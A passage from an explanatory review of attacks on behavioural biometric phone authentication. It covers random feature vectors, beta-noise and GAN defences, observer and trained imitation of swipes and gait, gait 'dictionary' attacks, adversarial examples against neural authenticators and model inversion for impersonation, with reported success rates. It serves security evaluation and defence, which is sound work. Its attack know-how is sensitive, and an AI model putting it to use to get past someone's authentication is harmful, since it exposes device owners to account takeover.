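The formula puts little noise around the user's samples, although Zhao and colleagues describe the noise as lying there. When μ is 0.5 or less, the density at a value *x* is proportional to *x*^(−μ) × (1 − *x*)^(−0.5). This is high near the ends of the range and lowest at μ/(μ + 0.5), which is 0.286 for μ = 0.2. At the user's average of 0.2, the noise is about 0.67 times as dense as uniform noise. If all 27 touch features had that average, the noise at the user's average vector would be 0.67²⁷, or about one 50,000th, as dense as uniform noise. Training therefore includes very little noise that looks like the user.

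The simple classifier from the previous section, which accepts a swipe if its 27 features average above 0.30, shows how training on artificial impostors helps. The user's features are near 0.35, so the noise vectors average about 0.57. To reject them, the classifier also needs an upper limit, and might accept only averages between 0.30 and 0.38. It would still accept nearly all of the user's swipes, but the share of random vectors it accepts would fall from 99.98% to 1.5%.

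The noise cannot fill the feature space. An average user in the touch data has about 2,600 training swipes, and therefore about 2,600 noise vectors, while a 27-dimensional cube has 134 million corners. The motion models have about 240 noise vectors each, spread over 562 features. The defence works only if the network generalises from these few examples to the rest of the space.

### What does the noise cost?

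The table gives the neural network's results, again at the threshold where the FAR and FRR were closest.

| Signal and training data | Other people's samples accepted | Random vectors accepted | Random raw swipes accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motion, no defence | 21.5% | 20% | – |
| Motion, with beta noise | 17.0% | 0% | – |
| Touch, no defence | 32.5% | 30% | 32% |
| Touch, with beta noise | 37.5% | 0% | 26% |
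| Touch, with beta noise and random raw swipes | 38.0% | 0% | 0% |

On motion data, the noise improved the network's results against both people and random vectors. On touch data, the FAR rose by five percentage points, and the FRR probably rose by about as much because of how the researchers chose the threshold. For the touch network, this loss of accuracy is larger than the effect of any single testing flaw in the FETA study.

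Zhao and colleagues claim that the defence has "little to no effect" on accuracy. This fits most of their results, since the FAR stayed the same or fell in 13 of the 16 combinations of classifier and signal (which include faces and voices). But the neural network on touch had the largest increase in FAR. A random forest would have been a better choice for these swipes. Training it with beta noise cut its acceptance of random vectors from 23% to about 0%, while its FAR stayed at 21%.

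Whether the touch network's extra errors are worth accepting depends on the attacker. For a server that accepts feature vectors over the internet, cutting the success rate of random vectors from 30% to about zero matters far more than a five-point rise in FAR. But if the phone does all the processing and the main worry is a thief swiping on the screen, adding noise makes this network less secure.

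The zeros in the table are rounded, so the true AR could be as large as 0.5%. An attacker would then need about 200 attempts on average. A low average can also hide unprotected users. In the voice data, two users' random forest classifiers still had large acceptance regions after the researchers added noise.

### Why random swipes got past the noise

Beta noise alone only slightly reduced the share of random raw swipes that each model accepted, from 32% to 26% for the neural network and from 45% to 44% for the linear support vector machine.

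Zhao and colleagues attribute this to the tiny volume that the random swipes occupy after feature extraction. If about 2,600 noise vectors were spread evenly through the feature space, the expected number in that volume would be about 0.007, so the network almost certainly trained on no noise from there. Raw inputs can therefore have a high acceptance rate even when the AR is about zero, because the attacker's swipes may all fall in a tiny part of the space that the network still accepts.

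The network may also have learned an easier way to spot the noise. The four direction features are always 0 or 1 in real swipes, whereas a beta distribution produces values in between. The network could reject nearly all the noise, and nearly all uniformly random vectors, by checking those four entries, without learning anything more about the user. Random raw swipes would pass that check because the software would compute their direction features as 0 or 1. The study did not test this explanation, but a developer could by rounding the four entries in the noise to 0 or 1 and repeating the experiment.

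To stop the random swipes, Zhao and colleagues generated random recordings, extracted their features and added the resulting vectors to the training set as impostors. The user's samples, other people's samples, beta noise and random swipes each made up a quarter of the set. The neural network's acceptance rate for random raw swipes fell to about zero. Its false acceptance rate (FAR) was 38.0%, half a percentage point higher than with beta noise alone.

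But the swipes in training and testing came from the same random process, which produces wandering paths. An attacker could instead generate straight lines at constant speed, or smooth curves that slow down before the finger lifts. The features of such swipes might fall outside the region that the wandering paths cover, and the study did not test a network on any kind of random swipe absent from its training data.

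### Artificial people instead of noise

A developer can also train a second neural network, called a generator, to turn random numbers into artificial samples that resemble real behaviour. The usual method is a generative adversarial network (GAN), which trains the generator against a discriminator like those in the autoencoder by Hu and colleagues.

The discriminator estimates *D*, the probability that a sample is real. It is trained to raise the average of log *D*(real) plus the average of log(1 − *D*(artificial)), while the generator is trained to lower this sum. If the discriminator gives real samples 0.9 and artificial ones 0.2, the sum is log 0.9 + log 0.8 ≈ −0.33. If the artificial samples become so realistic that the discriminator outputs 0.5 for everything, the sum falls to 2 × log 0.5 ≈ −1.39.

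Agrawal and colleagues trained two GANs for each user of a touch system, one to generate swipes like the user's and the other to generate swipes like other people's. They added both kinds to the training data with matching labels. They tried between 100 and 1,000 artificial swipes, and 250 gave the lowest validation error.

The researchers had introduced this design in *Defending Touch-based Continuous Authentication Systems from Active Adversaries Using Generative Adversarial Networks* (2021). That paper tested it against ordinary impostors and a population attack, which generates feature vectors from statistics about many people, but not against random vectors. The 2022 paper added random vectors and the swipes from other datasets. The researchers left attacks that need the user's own data, or trained human or robotic imitators, to future work.

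The GANs reduced the acceptance of random vectors but did not come close to eliminating it:

| Attack | FAR without GANs | FAR with GANs |
|---|---|---|
| Population attack, average | 27.5% | 14% |
| Population attack, range over four classifiers | 24–34% | 9–20% |
| Random vectors, average | 21.5% | 12.5% |
| Random vectors, range over four classifiers | 9–27% | 4–23% |

The paper's abstract describes the averages as increases in the FAR. That can't be right for random vectors. Without GANs, the highest FAR was 27% and the lowest rate for ordinary impostors was 7%, so no increase could exceed 20 points. The figures make sense as averages of the FAR itself.

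At 12.5% per attempt, an attacker has about a 49% chance of getting in within five tries, compared with 70% at 21.5%. The GANs had little effect on convenience, since the FRR was between 2.9% and 4.5% for every classifier, with or without them. They also lowered the FAR for swipes from the other datasets.

When GANs were used in training, the neural network's FAR for random vectors was somewhere between 4% and 23%. Agrawal and colleagues found that, of the four classifiers, the support vector machine resisted the attacks best overall, followed closely by the random forest. Against swipes from other datasets, the neural network appears to have had the second-highest half total error rate (HTER), the average of FAR and FRR.

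A GAN's generator is trained to produce realistic samples, which helps explain why so many random vectors still passed. Its artificial impostors should lie close to real people's data and leave the distant parts of the feature space empty. The artificial swipes made to resemble the genuine user's might even enlarge the acceptance region by making the user's class more varied. Agrawal and colleagues didn't test the two GANs separately or compare them with beta noise.

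### Noise and generated impostors compared on gait

In *iCTGAN*, Mo and Kumar made that comparison for gait, testing a system with no defence, with beta noise, and with impostors generated by a conditional tabular GAN. This network suits tables that mix counts, such as the number of peaks in a recording, with continuous measurements, such as average acceleration. When a continuous feature's values form several clusters, the network identifies each value's cluster and scales the value within it. It also generates samples to match a chosen value of a discrete feature, which helps it cover rare values.

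This GAN was trained only on feature vectors from people other than the user. Its output was added to the real impostor samples in the authentication model's training data, so the design added no artificial samples of the user.

The researchers used three sets of recordings:

- The motion data from the 2020 study, with 30 people wearing a phone at the waist.
- Recordings of 55 people who walked for two to four minutes with a phone in their right trouser pocket.
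- Recordings of 40 people who wore a smartwatch and walked along a corridor in two sessions of about two minutes each.

They tested the same four types of classifier as Zhao and colleagues. The table gives the average AR over the four, with the highest in brackets.

| Recordings | No defence | Beta noise | GAN impostors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone at waist, 30 people | 12% (24%) | 1% (7.1%) | 0.75% (3.26%) |
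| Phone in pocket, 55 people | 4.75% (9.68%) | 0.25% (1.38%) | 0% (0.12%) |
| Smartwatch, 40 people | 7.75% (18.9%) | 3.75% (7.14%) | 2.5% (3.23%) |

Some of the averages are inconsistent with the maximums. With beta noise at the waist, for instance, one classifier at 7.1% would by itself bring the average of four to about 1.8%, but the reported average is 1%. Even so, both defences helped on all three datasets, and training with GAN impostors gave the lower average and maximum each time.

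The maximums are also upper limits on the neural network's AR. With GAN impostors, these limits were 3.26% with the phone at the waist, 0.12% with the phone in the pocket and 3.23% on the watch. With beta noise, they were 7.1%, 1.38% and 7.14%. At the watch's limit of 3.23%, an attacker would need about 31 attempts on average.

Mo and Kumar claim only that the new method did better than beta noise in most of their experiments. On the watch data, the neural network trained with GAN impostors had an HTER of 13.7%, much higher than the other classifiers. They had no explanation for this and left it for later work. A developer who chose this defence by its AR alone could therefore end up with a network that rejects random numbers but makes many mistakes with real people.

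It is also unclear why the GAN impostors worked so well. A perfect generator would produce samples from the same distribution as real impostors, which would do little to fill the empty space. This generator may have been imperfect and produced impostors more varied than the real ones. Or the larger number of impostor samples may have made the classifiers more inclined to reject. A control experiment could instead add the same number of repeated samples from real impostors. If that reduced the AR as much, the GAN would be unnecessary.

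Beta noise is much simpler to produce because it needs only the user's average for each feature, while a GAN needs other people's data and must be trained, which took 300 passes through the data in this study. Mo and Kumar suggest combining the two, which could cover both the empty space and the space near real people, but they did not test it.

### An attacker who knows about the defence

None of these studies tested an attacker who adapted the random vectors to evade the defence. In each study, the attacker drew every number uniformly, whether or not the model had trained on noise. These tests therefore measure protection against an attacker who does not know about the defence, even though the formula for beta noise is public.

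An attacker can often fool the example classifier, which accepts averages between 0.30 and 0.38, by drawing each number from 0 to 0.7 instead of 0 to 1. The average of the 27 numbers is then usually near 0.35, and about 68% of the vectors pass, compared with 1.5% before. The attacker doesn't have to know the user's average, because they can try several ranges and see which one works. A real network might detect these vectors in another way, for example because their values are more scattered than the user's, so the 68% is not a prediction for real systems. Still, the example shows that a low AR measures protection against only one way of drawing the numbers.

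The result for random raw swipes comes closest to such a test. An attacker who knew that a network had trained on beta noise could generate random swipes, compute their features and submit those vectors instead of uniform ones. The attacker would need to know how the system computes its features, which the original attack does not require. Submitting vectors from random swipes would have worked 26% of the time against the neural network on touch. A developer who exposes only the feature interface therefore has a reason to train on random raw inputs too.

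*Forgery-Resistant Touch-based Authentication on Mobile Devices* (2015) considers a better-informed attacker, but one who replays touch data rather than submitting random numbers. People swipe differently when the screen settings change, so the system varies the setting. Even an attacker who has the user's touch data for every setting then doesn't know which data to replay. In tests on data from 25 people, using five settings along each axis of the screen, the system resisted forgery much better than earlier ones. The attacker can know exactly how the defence works, because its security depends on hiding the current setting. Varying the setting would not necessarily shrink the acceptance region, so the system would still need a separate test with random vectors.

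An attacker who can change the training data could also use beta noise against the system. Zhao and colleagues warn that if the attacker labelled the noise as the user's own samples, the acceptance region could grow to nearly the whole feature space. They did not test this attack. It would be easiest during enrolment, when the system has no earlier model to check the samples against. Later, if the system retrains on whatever it accepts, an attacker could do the same thing more slowly by submitting samples that gradually become less like the user's.

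## How much does an impostor gain by imitating the user?

In the studies that allow a comparison, error rates were about two to four times as high against impostors who had watched the user as against those who hadn't. Attackers who trained with feedback, or who could choose from many recorded ways of walking, sometimes did far better. The papers on the two neural systems with the lowest error rates in this section report no tests of either method.

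An observer can see where a finger lands, which way it moves and roughly how fast, but not the exact contact area or the phone's small rotations. Someone who trains with feedback learns how far each attempt was from the user's behaviour, including in features that nobody can see. An attacker with a large stock of recorded behaviour can search it for someone who already moves like the user instead of learning to do so.

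The usual labels for effort do not separate these cases. *Dictionary Attack on IMU-based Gait Authentication* (Kumar, Isik and Mohan, 2023) counts watching a video and making a couple of attempts as minimal effort. Mayrhofer and colleagues grade a study in which untrained amateurs imitated movements from videos as "advanced effort".

### What an observer learns from a few swipes

Lamb, Millar and Fuentes (2020), in *Swipe Dynamics as a Means of Authentication*, measured the gain from watching most directly. Their app asked people to log in by pushing a dialog box sideways off the screen. Volunteers from an office worked in groups of three:

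1. The victim swiped 10 or 20 times.
2. A "blind" attacker, who had not seen the victim swipe, made the same number of attempts.
3. The victim swiped again while another attacker watched over their shoulder.
4. The observer made the same number of attempts.

The researchers recorded 38 sessions, but six victims had too few usable swipes, which left 32. For each victim, they trained three models, none of them a neural network, on the first ten swipes. Each model fits one or more bell-shaped distributions to the victim's features and scores a new swipe by how probable it is under them. The features are the finger's position, velocity, acceleration, direction and contact size at evenly spaced moments.

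Ten swipes are too few to estimate reliably how all these features vary together. The shrunk covariance model therefore reduces the estimated correlations between them, while the Bayesian Gaussian uses information from other users. The infinite mixture allows for several habits, such as swiping sometimes with the left hand and sometimes with the right.

| Model | Mean EER, blind | Mean EER, observer | Median EER, blind | Median EER, observer |
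|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shrunk covariance | 5.07% | 16.06% | 0% | 9.55% |
| Bayesian Gaussian | 4.54% | 16.10% | 0% | 5.96% |
| Infinite mixture | 4.99% | 15.70% | 0% | 9.27% |

The lowest mean equal error rate (EER) was 4.54% against blind attackers and 15.70% against observers, but these figures come from different models. Within any one model, the mean EER was about 11 percentage points higher against observers than against blind attackers, which more than tripled it.

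Part of the gain could come simply from copying the direction of the push. If the victim always pushes the box to the right, a blind attacker who pushes it to the left will probably fail every time, while an attacker who has glimpsed the victim's push can avoid that mistake. Contact size and the exact pattern of acceleration are much harder to pick up by eye.

The gain was very uneven because some victims were much easier to imitate than others. At least half of the victims had an EER of zero against the blind attacker, and the medians against observers were well below the means. The individual figures are rough, because with ten attempts one extra accepted swipe raises the false acceptance rate (FAR) by ten percentage points.

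A phone would probably accept more of an observer's swipes than these EERs suggest. At the equal-error threshold, the models also rejected about 16% of the victims' own swipes. A threshold chosen for blind attackers would be looser, so it would reject fewer of the victim's swipes and accept more of the observer's.

Each group apparently shared a phone, so the blind attackers used the victim's phone without imitating the victim, a comparison that BehavePassDB lacked. The increase is therefore probably due to watching the victim rather than to a difference between phones. Lamb and colleagues, who worked for the authentication company Callsign, concluded that another person's swipes are generally difficult to replicate precisely, which is truer of the typical victim than of those with the highest error rates.

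### Imitating from a video

A video gives the attacker more time to study the user. Mayrhofer and colleagues describe a test of a system that recognises hand gestures in the air. Attackers could replay the video, rewind it and watch it in slow motion.

Lee and Lee (2017), in *Implicit Smartphone User Authentication with Sensors and Contextual Machine Learning*, tested imitation attacks on a system that combines motion data from a phone and a smartwatch. The system uses kernel ridge regression, a non-neural method that fits a smooth function to separate the user from other people. Participants watched a video of the victim doing a task, then copied the victim as closely as they could. The researchers repeated the attack 20 times for each victim and measured how long the attackers kept their access.

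About 10% of imitators still had access after six seconds, and none did after 18 seconds. In ordinary use, the system accepted 2.8% of other people's six-second samples, so imitation seems to have raised the chance of passing the first check by a factor of about 3.6. Lee and Lee estimated the chance of passing three checks in a row as 0.028³, or about 0.002%, but they used the rate for people who weren't imitating anyone. The imitators' 10% rate would give 0.1³, or 0.1%, which is about 45 times higher. Both estimates assume that the checks are independent, but someone who imitates one movement well is likely to imitate the next one well too.

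### Training with feedback

*Forgery-Resistant Touch-based Authentication on Mobile Devices* argued in 2015 that swipes should be harder to imitate than typing. A swipe has about 30 features, and moving one point of its path changes several of them. In the proposed system, an attacker would also have to learn how the user adapts to different screen settings. The paper left tests of trained human attackers to future work.

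The connection between features can also help the attacker. Distance, velocity and direction all come from the same short path, so someone who draws the right path at the right speed gets them all right, without having to control 30 features separately or even know what they are.

A year later, Khan, Hengartner and Vogel, in *Targeted Mimicry Attacks on Touch Input Based Implicit Authentication Schemes*, reported tests of trained attackers. They tested three different touch systems with 256 pairs of attacker and victim. Attackers who had only looked over the victim's shoulder got past the systems 84% of the time, and most of the successful ones had watched for less than two minutes. (Lamb and colleagues wrote in 2020 that they knew of no study with over-the-shoulder attackers, so they seem to have missed this one.)

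The researchers also built an app in which attackers could practise against a victim's recorded touch data. CrySP, a research group at the University of Waterloo, reports on its *Mimicker* page about the app that the success rate after this training was 86%, even though the attackers had only partial knowledge of the features. This is little more than the 84% from watching, but the training makes the attack possible for someone who has never seen the victim and has only a stolen file of their swipes. CrySP concludes that touch authentication is unsuitable as a security measure.

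Typing gives the attacker fewer things to control. When the text is fixed, the keys and their order are known, so the attacker mainly has to hold each key and pause between keys for the right time. In *Augmented Reality-based Mimicry Attacks on Behaviour-Based Smartphone Authentication* (2018), the same three researchers used augmented reality, which overlays computer graphics on a view of the real world, to prompt attackers with these times as they typed. They call the attack relatively narrow but expect the method to work on other kinds of input. Khan, Hengartner and Vogel developed the work further in *Mimicry Attacks on Smartphone Keystroke Authentication* (2020).

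Gait is harder to control, and trained imitators have had mixed results. Kumar and colleagues summarise four attempts, none of which appears to have used a neural network to judge the imitators:

- Stang and colleagues (2007) showed 13 imitators a live plot of their acceleration and a score for how well it matched the target. Each made 15 attempts at each of five walks, all by one person. Some scored above 50%, but critics objected to the single target and to the use of a correlation as the measure of success.
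- Mjaaland and colleagues selected six imitators for one target and gave them feedback between sessions. None succeeded. Another imitator trained for six weeks and kept reaching plateaus, though the data were too limited for a firm conclusion.
- Muaaz and Mayrhofer (2017) used five trained mime artists and four victims. The mimes watched and rehearsed for ten minutes, then received live feedback. Their best attempt matched 25% of the target's walk, when the system required 50%.
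- Kumar and his co-workers put one imitator on a treadmill and gave feedback on the sensor features instead of on how the walk looked. The average FAR over 18 users rose from 4% to 26%.

The studies by Mjaaland and by Muaaz suggest why gait resists imitation. People found it hard to concentrate on several aspects of a walk at once, and too much training made their walking mechanical. The more the mimes tried, the more irregular steps they produced, and the system discarded 27% of their attempts as outliers. A treadmill makes imitation somewhat easier because the imitator no longer has to think about speed. But an accelerometer in a pocket records only the motion at that point, so a walk that looks convincing may not match the user's recorded gait.

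### Choosing from 178 walks

The treadmill experiments gave Kumar and colleagues the idea for an attack that needs much less training. They recruited nine people who differed in height, weight, age, waist size and gender, and asked them to walk in up to 21 ways: at nine speeds from 1.4 to 3.0 miles per hour, and at four settings each for step length, step width and thigh lift. This produced a "dictionary" of 178 gait patterns, each at least 100 steps long.

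In the proposed attack, the attacker obtains a recording of the victim's gait, for example through a data breach, and looks for the closest pattern in the dictionary. The person who produced that pattern then takes the victim's phone and walks with the same settings, so nobody has to learn to walk like someone else.

The dictionary needs several people because the same instruction affects them differently. When one imitator walked faster, the number of acceleration peaks along one axis tended to rise (correlation +0.7), while for another it tended to fall (−0.75). An attacker therefore can't just adjust one walker's speed until the features match.

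The victims were 55 people who had walked along a corridor with a phone in their right trouser pocket. Kumar and colleagues trained binary models on each person's first session and tested them on the second, using eight seconds of walking for each decision. They used five types of classifier, of which only the multilayer perceptron was a neural network, and all 15 combinations of four kinds of sensor data. The table gives the average FAR over the sensor combinations.

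| Classifier | FAR, other participants | FAR, most successful dictionary walk |
|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | 5% | 53% |
| Multilayer perceptron | 3% | 56% |
| Logistic regression | 7% | 62% |
| Random forest | 9% | 62% |
| Nearest neighbour | 4% | 64% |

(An earlier passage in the paper gives the increase as 32–40%, but those figures match the average of FAR and FRR, not the FAR.)

The first column averages over all the other participants, while the second uses whichever of the 178 walks worked best. The best of many attempts will beat the average even without any skill. Suppose that a randomly chosen person has a 5% chance of walking enough like a given victim to pass. With nine people who each have one way of walking, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95⁹ ≈ 37%. With 178 independent patterns, it would be above 99.9%. The real patterns aren't independent, because they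 come from only nine people, but the example shows how much the result can depend on picking the best attempt.

A fairer comparison would set the best dictionary walk against the best of the 54 other participants. Those participants were also at a disadvantage because each had supplied five samples to the training data, while the nine dictionary walkers had supplied none. The flaw that Georgiev and colleagues measured for swipes therefore probably lowered the figures in the first column but not the second.

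The experiment also assumed that the attacker would pick the right walking pattern. Kumar and colleagues tried every pattern and reported the best, leaving the attacker to predict it from a recording of the victim. Trying all 178 patterns on a real phone would take at least 8 seconds each, or about 24 minutes in total, and a continuous system would probably lock long before then.

The imitators also didn't return to repeat the walks that had fooled the model, so the evidence that they could is indirect. Kumar and colleagues measured the overlap between the distributions of acceleration values in different parts of the recordings, where 1 means the distributions are identical. In one example, two stretches with the same short steps had an overlap of 0.86, while stretches with different step lengths had overlaps of 0.67 to 0.76. This suggests that walks at the same setting were fairly repeatable,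 but the researchers didn't test whether a repeated walk would fool the model again.

Still, with the support vector machine and the accelerometer alone, none of the 178 walks raised the FAR for 11 of the 55 people. Combining all four kinds of sensor data increased that number to 18, but most of the others remained badly exposed. Similarity in age or build didn't seem to help the imitators, so a victim could not easily guess who posed a threat. Kumar and colleagues expect a larger dictionary to work against more victims.

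They left deep learning models to future work. Wang and colleagues tested metric-learning networks on gait against recordings from 744 strangers, but their results don't fill this gap because the published success rates are averages over all the attacking walks. The best walk for each victim could have succeeded much more often than the average.

### Two neural systems that rejected most imitators

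Hu and colleagues tested their one-class autoencoder, which trains only on the owner's motion data, against imitators. In each of 20 rounds, one of the 20 volunteers acted as the owner and the other 19 as attackers, who watched the owner use the phone and then tried to use it the same way. The system accepted 1.63% of the attackers' samples and had an equal error rate (EER) of 1.51%.

That FAR is about twice the 0.77% for ordinary impostors in HMOG, the public dataset in the researchers' main test. But HMOG contains different people, and the researchers didn't report how often the volunteers passed without imitating anyone. The difference could come from imitation, from sharing the phone or from the change of participants. The researchers also didn't report how long the attackers watched, how many attempts they made or whether they found out which attempts had worked.

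Half a second of motion data gives an observer little to copy. They can see the angle of the phone and the owner's posture, but can hardly see the small movements that each tap causes. Feedback might help an impostor imitate those movements, so it matters that the description doesn't mention feedback.

*BioMoTouch* reports an imitation test with eight attackers, each randomly paired with one of eight users. The attackers watched their user press the screen, then copied the finger's position and the way it pressed. Each made 100 attempts, and the system accepted about four of the 800 (0.51%). Even if all four were against the same user, that user's FAR would be only about 4%, so none of the eight was easy to imitate.

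Unlike the swipe and gait systems, this system relies partly on the shape of the user's finger, which an attacker can't copy through practice. The touchscreen records a coarse image of the contact between finger and glass, and the motion sensors record how the phone moves during the press. A network combines the two, and a one-class support vector machine makes the decision. Against ordinary impostors, the EER was 1.00% with the screen alone, 1.02% with motion alone and 0.27% with both. The researchers report the imitation test only for the combined system, so it isn't clear which part stopped the imitators.

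In two further tests, the attacker had the right finger, or a copy of it, but not the right behaviour. In one, the researchers made replicas of eight users' fingers from plaster powder and sodium alginate, a soft moulding material, and the system accepted 0.90% of presses made with them. (The paper's abstract says all the rates were below 0.90%.) In the other, a "puppet" attack, the attacker pressed the victim's limp finger against the screen, as if the victim were asleep. The system accepted 0.51% of these presses, while a commercial fingerprint reader accepted all of them. Since the finger was genuine, the system must have detected something wrong in how it pressed or how the phone moved.

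A more capable attacker would combine the two approaches, using a replica while imitating the user's press. The researchers describe no such test.

### Better models or weaker attackers?

The table compares the studies that reported results for both ordinary impostors and imitators. It gives the Bayesian Gaussian results for Lamb and colleagues and the neural network results for Kumar and colleagues.

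| Study | Attackers | Preparation and feedback | Attempts | Ordinary impostors | Imitators |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lamb and colleagues, swipes | One observer per victim | Watched 10 or 20 swipes, no feedback described | 10 or 20 each | EER 4.54% | EER 16.10% |
| Lee and Lee, phone and watch motion | Other participants | Watched a video, no feedback described | 20 per victim | FAR 2.8% | 10% passed the first six seconds |
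| Hu and colleagues, phone motion | 19 per victim | Watched the owner, feedback not stated | Not stated | FAR 0.77% | FAR 1.63% |
| *BioMoTouch*, screen presses | One per victim, eight in all | Watched the user, no feedback described | 100 each | EER 0.27% | FAR 0.51% |
| Kumar and colleagues, gait | Nine | No imitation of the victim, best walk chosen afterwards | 178 walks per victim | FAR 3% | FAR 56% |

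In the first four rows, imitation multiplied the error rate by 3.5, 3.6, 2.1 and 1.9. These ratios are approximate, since some compare different measures or different people. But they suggest that the two neural systems accepted few imitators mainly because they accepted few strangers even without imitation. Better models or richer signals seem to help against an impostor who has only watched the user, but it is uncertain how much, because Hu and colleagues split each owner's data at random, and the participants in the BioMoTouch imitation test sat still and pressed one marked spot.

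The gait models had a low error rate against strangers but were still vulnerable to a well-chosen attacker. The neural network had the lowest FAR of the five classifiers, at 3%, yet it accepted more than half of the samples from the most damaging walk. Neither Hu and colleagues nor the BioMoTouch researchers chose attackers for their similarity to the victim. The BioMoTouch threat model includes attackers who repeatedly compare their presses with the victim's and adjust them, but the paper describes a test in which attackers only watched and copied.

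The 84% success rate for observers in the 2016 touch study is harder to reconcile with the 16% in the swipe study. The gap may arise partly because the studies count different things. If each of an attacker's swipes had an independent 16% chance of passing, the chance that at least one of ten would pass is 1 − 0.84¹⁰ ≈ 83%. If a bypass instead required several acceptances in a row, it would be much harder, and the 84% rate would mean that the touch systems of 2016 were far weaker than the swipe models of 2020.

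Better models therefore probably explain much of the resistance to observers, but the evidence for resistance to imitation in general comes from weak attackers. To tell whether the models are better or the attackers are weak, researchers would have to let the same attackers train with feedback against both an older system and a neural one. They should also search for people who already behave much like the victim, as Kumar and colleagues propose doing for gait. Such a search matters even for a system that measures the finger. If one person in 20 had a thumb and a way of pressing close enough to the victim's, a randomly assigned attacker would fail 95% of the time, but one who could recruit 50 people would have a 92% chance of finding a match.

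## What can an attacker compute from a copy of the model or from population data?

With a copy of the model, an attacker can compute small changes to a recording that alter the network's decision, and test the result privately before submitting it. With population data, they can work out which behaviour is typical and submit that. In *Revisiting the Security of Biometric Authentication Systems Against Statistical Attacks*, Habib, Khan and colleagues (2023) found that touch samples computed this way got past a neural network for 36% of users on the first attempt and for 91% within five attempts.

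### Small changes computed from the network

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, usually slightly, to make a network misclassify it. To find the alteration, the attacker computes the gradient, which is the rate at which the network's score changes with each input number.

The small network described earlier computes *z* = 3 × speed + 3 × area − 2.5. It gives the impostor's swipe, with a speed of 0.9 and a contact area of −0.6, a score of 0.17. The gradient of *z* is (3, 3), so raising either feature raises the score. If the attacker adds 0.35 to both, *z* rises from −1.6 to 0.5 and the score rises to 0.62, so a phone with a threshold of 0.60 accepts the swipe.

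With more inputs, each change can be much smaller. If a network took 600 readings, each with a weight of 0.1 or −0.1, moving every reading by 0.035 in the direction of its weight's sign would also raise *z* by 2.1. This one-step method, called the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), computes *x*′ = *x* + ε × sign(*g*), where *g* is the gradient of whatever the attacker wants to increase and ε is the size of the change. In a deep network, the gradient varies from one input to another, so stronger methods take many small steps and recompute the gradient at each step. The Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA) instead changes only the few features with the most influence.

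In image recognition, adversarial changes have to be small so that people don't notice them. Nobody looks at a phone's accelerometer readings, so small changes are useful mainly for getting past automatic plausibility checks. An attacker who can submit any data could make large changes, or try random vectors on the copied model and submit one that it accepts.

Benegui and Ionescu (2020), in *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Systems for User Identification*, tested adversarial examples on phone motion data. They trained four convolutional networks to identify 50 people from HMOG and attacked them with four methods. Each network misclassified nearly 100% of the samples altered specifically for it. When they submitted the altered samples to the other networks, some methods' changes worked mainly on the original network, while others tended to work more generally. An attacker without a copy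 of the model could therefore train a similar one, compute the changes on that, and hope that they also fool the real system.

### Misidentification and impersonation

The near-100% figure comes from networks that matched each sample to one of 50 known people, and an attack succeeded if the network picked the wrong person. A phone has to decide whether a sample comes from one particular person, so the figure doesn't mean that an attacker could unlock almost any phone.

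Suppose an identification network gives a sample from Anna a score of 0.40 for Anna and 0.35 for Ben, with the rest spread over the other 48 people. A small change to the sample shifts the scores to 0.34 for Anna and 0.41 for Ben. The attack has made the network identify the wrong person, but Ben's phone would still reject the sample if it required a score of 0.60. The change also doesn't help an attacker who wanted to pass as Carl. If the wrong answers were spread evenly over the other 49 people, only about 2% would match the attacker's chosen victim.

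Benegui and Ionescu also consider locking the owner out by altering the owner's samples so that the network no longer recognises them. To break in, an attacker has to change somebody else's sample until it scores highly for the owner. The attacker can use the gradient to do this, as in the swipe example, so verification isn't necessarily safer. But the success rate has to be measured on this attack, preferably starting with samples from people outside the training data.

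### Rebuilding samples from the network's answers

An attacker may be able to impersonate a chosen user without a copy of the network if the system reveals enough about its decisions. *Model Inversion for Impersonation in Behavioral Authentication Systems* (Islam and Safavi-Naini, 2021) attacks systems that use one network for all users. For each sample, the network outputs a probability for each enrolled user that the sample is theirs. The system accepts an identity claim if it assigns a large enough share of the submitted samples to the claimed user.

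The attacker knows the features and the network's general structure, but doesn't know its weights or have any of its training data. In the experiments, the attacker also knew the number and size of the network's layers. The attacker can submit samples and see which user the network gives the highest probability, and what that probability is. They also have samples from people who are not enrolled in the system, which they could collect by paying volunteers to use the same app.

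The attack trains an inverse network, which takes a list of probabilities and produces a feature vector that should yield that list. Training it requires complete lists, but the system reveals only the highest probability in each. To estimate the rest, the attacker trains a substitute nearest-neighbour classifier on their own samples, labelled by the real network. If the real network returns "user 7, 0.90", the attacker divides the remaining 0.10 among the users that the substitute ranks as most similar. The estimates are rough, since on average only two or three of the substitute's top five users were also in the real network's top five.

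To impersonate user 7, the attacker gives the inverse network a list with 0.98 for that user and the remaining 0.02 spread over similar users. Slightly different lists produce more samples. A user counts as vulnerable in the table if the real network assigned at least 70% of the artificial samples to that user.

| System | Enrolled users | Features | Vulnerable users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Touchalytics, scrolling | 20 | 30 | 9 (45.0%) |
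| eDAC, drawing circles | 97 | 65 | 29 (29.89%) |

The paper's abstract calls these percentages average success probabilities, but they are shares of users.

The experiments don't quite support the abstract's further claim that the attack constructs the user's profile. They show that the network accepts the artificial samples, but earlier sections gave many examples of accepted samples that look nothing like the user's. For people in the attacker's own collection, the inverse network had an average squared error of about 0.01 on features scaled from 0 to 1, so it typically missed by about a tenth of the range. The paper doesn't compare the artificial samples with the victims' real ones.

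A simpler attack, submitting real samples instead of artificial ones, might work just as well. To train the substitute, the attacker must learn which user the real network assigns each of their samples to, so they already have real samples that it assigns to user 7. Islam and Safavi-Naini don't compare the two attacks. The weakness may lie mostly in the system's design, because a network that has to choose among enrolled users will assign even a stranger's swipe to one of them.

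The system would be harder to attack if it answered only yes or no to a claimed identity, because the attacker would not see the probability and would have to test each user separately. Limiting the number of queries would also help. The researchers increased every profile to at least 1,000 samples, so the attacker would need roughly 20,000 queries for Touchalytics and 97,000 for eDAC, and they left reducing that number to future work. Other attacks need far fewer queries. Lahrech and colleagues cite one that got past authentication systems up to 93% of the time with as few as 100.

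### Starting from typical behaviour

In a statistical attack, the attacker studies many other people's behaviour and submits samples that many of them could have produced. This doesn't require a copy of the model or any output from it beyond "accept" and "reject". The attacker also knows nothing about how the victim behaves, whereas the attack in the gait dictionary study would use a recording of the victim to choose the walkers. The attacker does need to know which features the system uses and have population data for the same task, since scrolling through a news feed may differ from swiping in a banking app.

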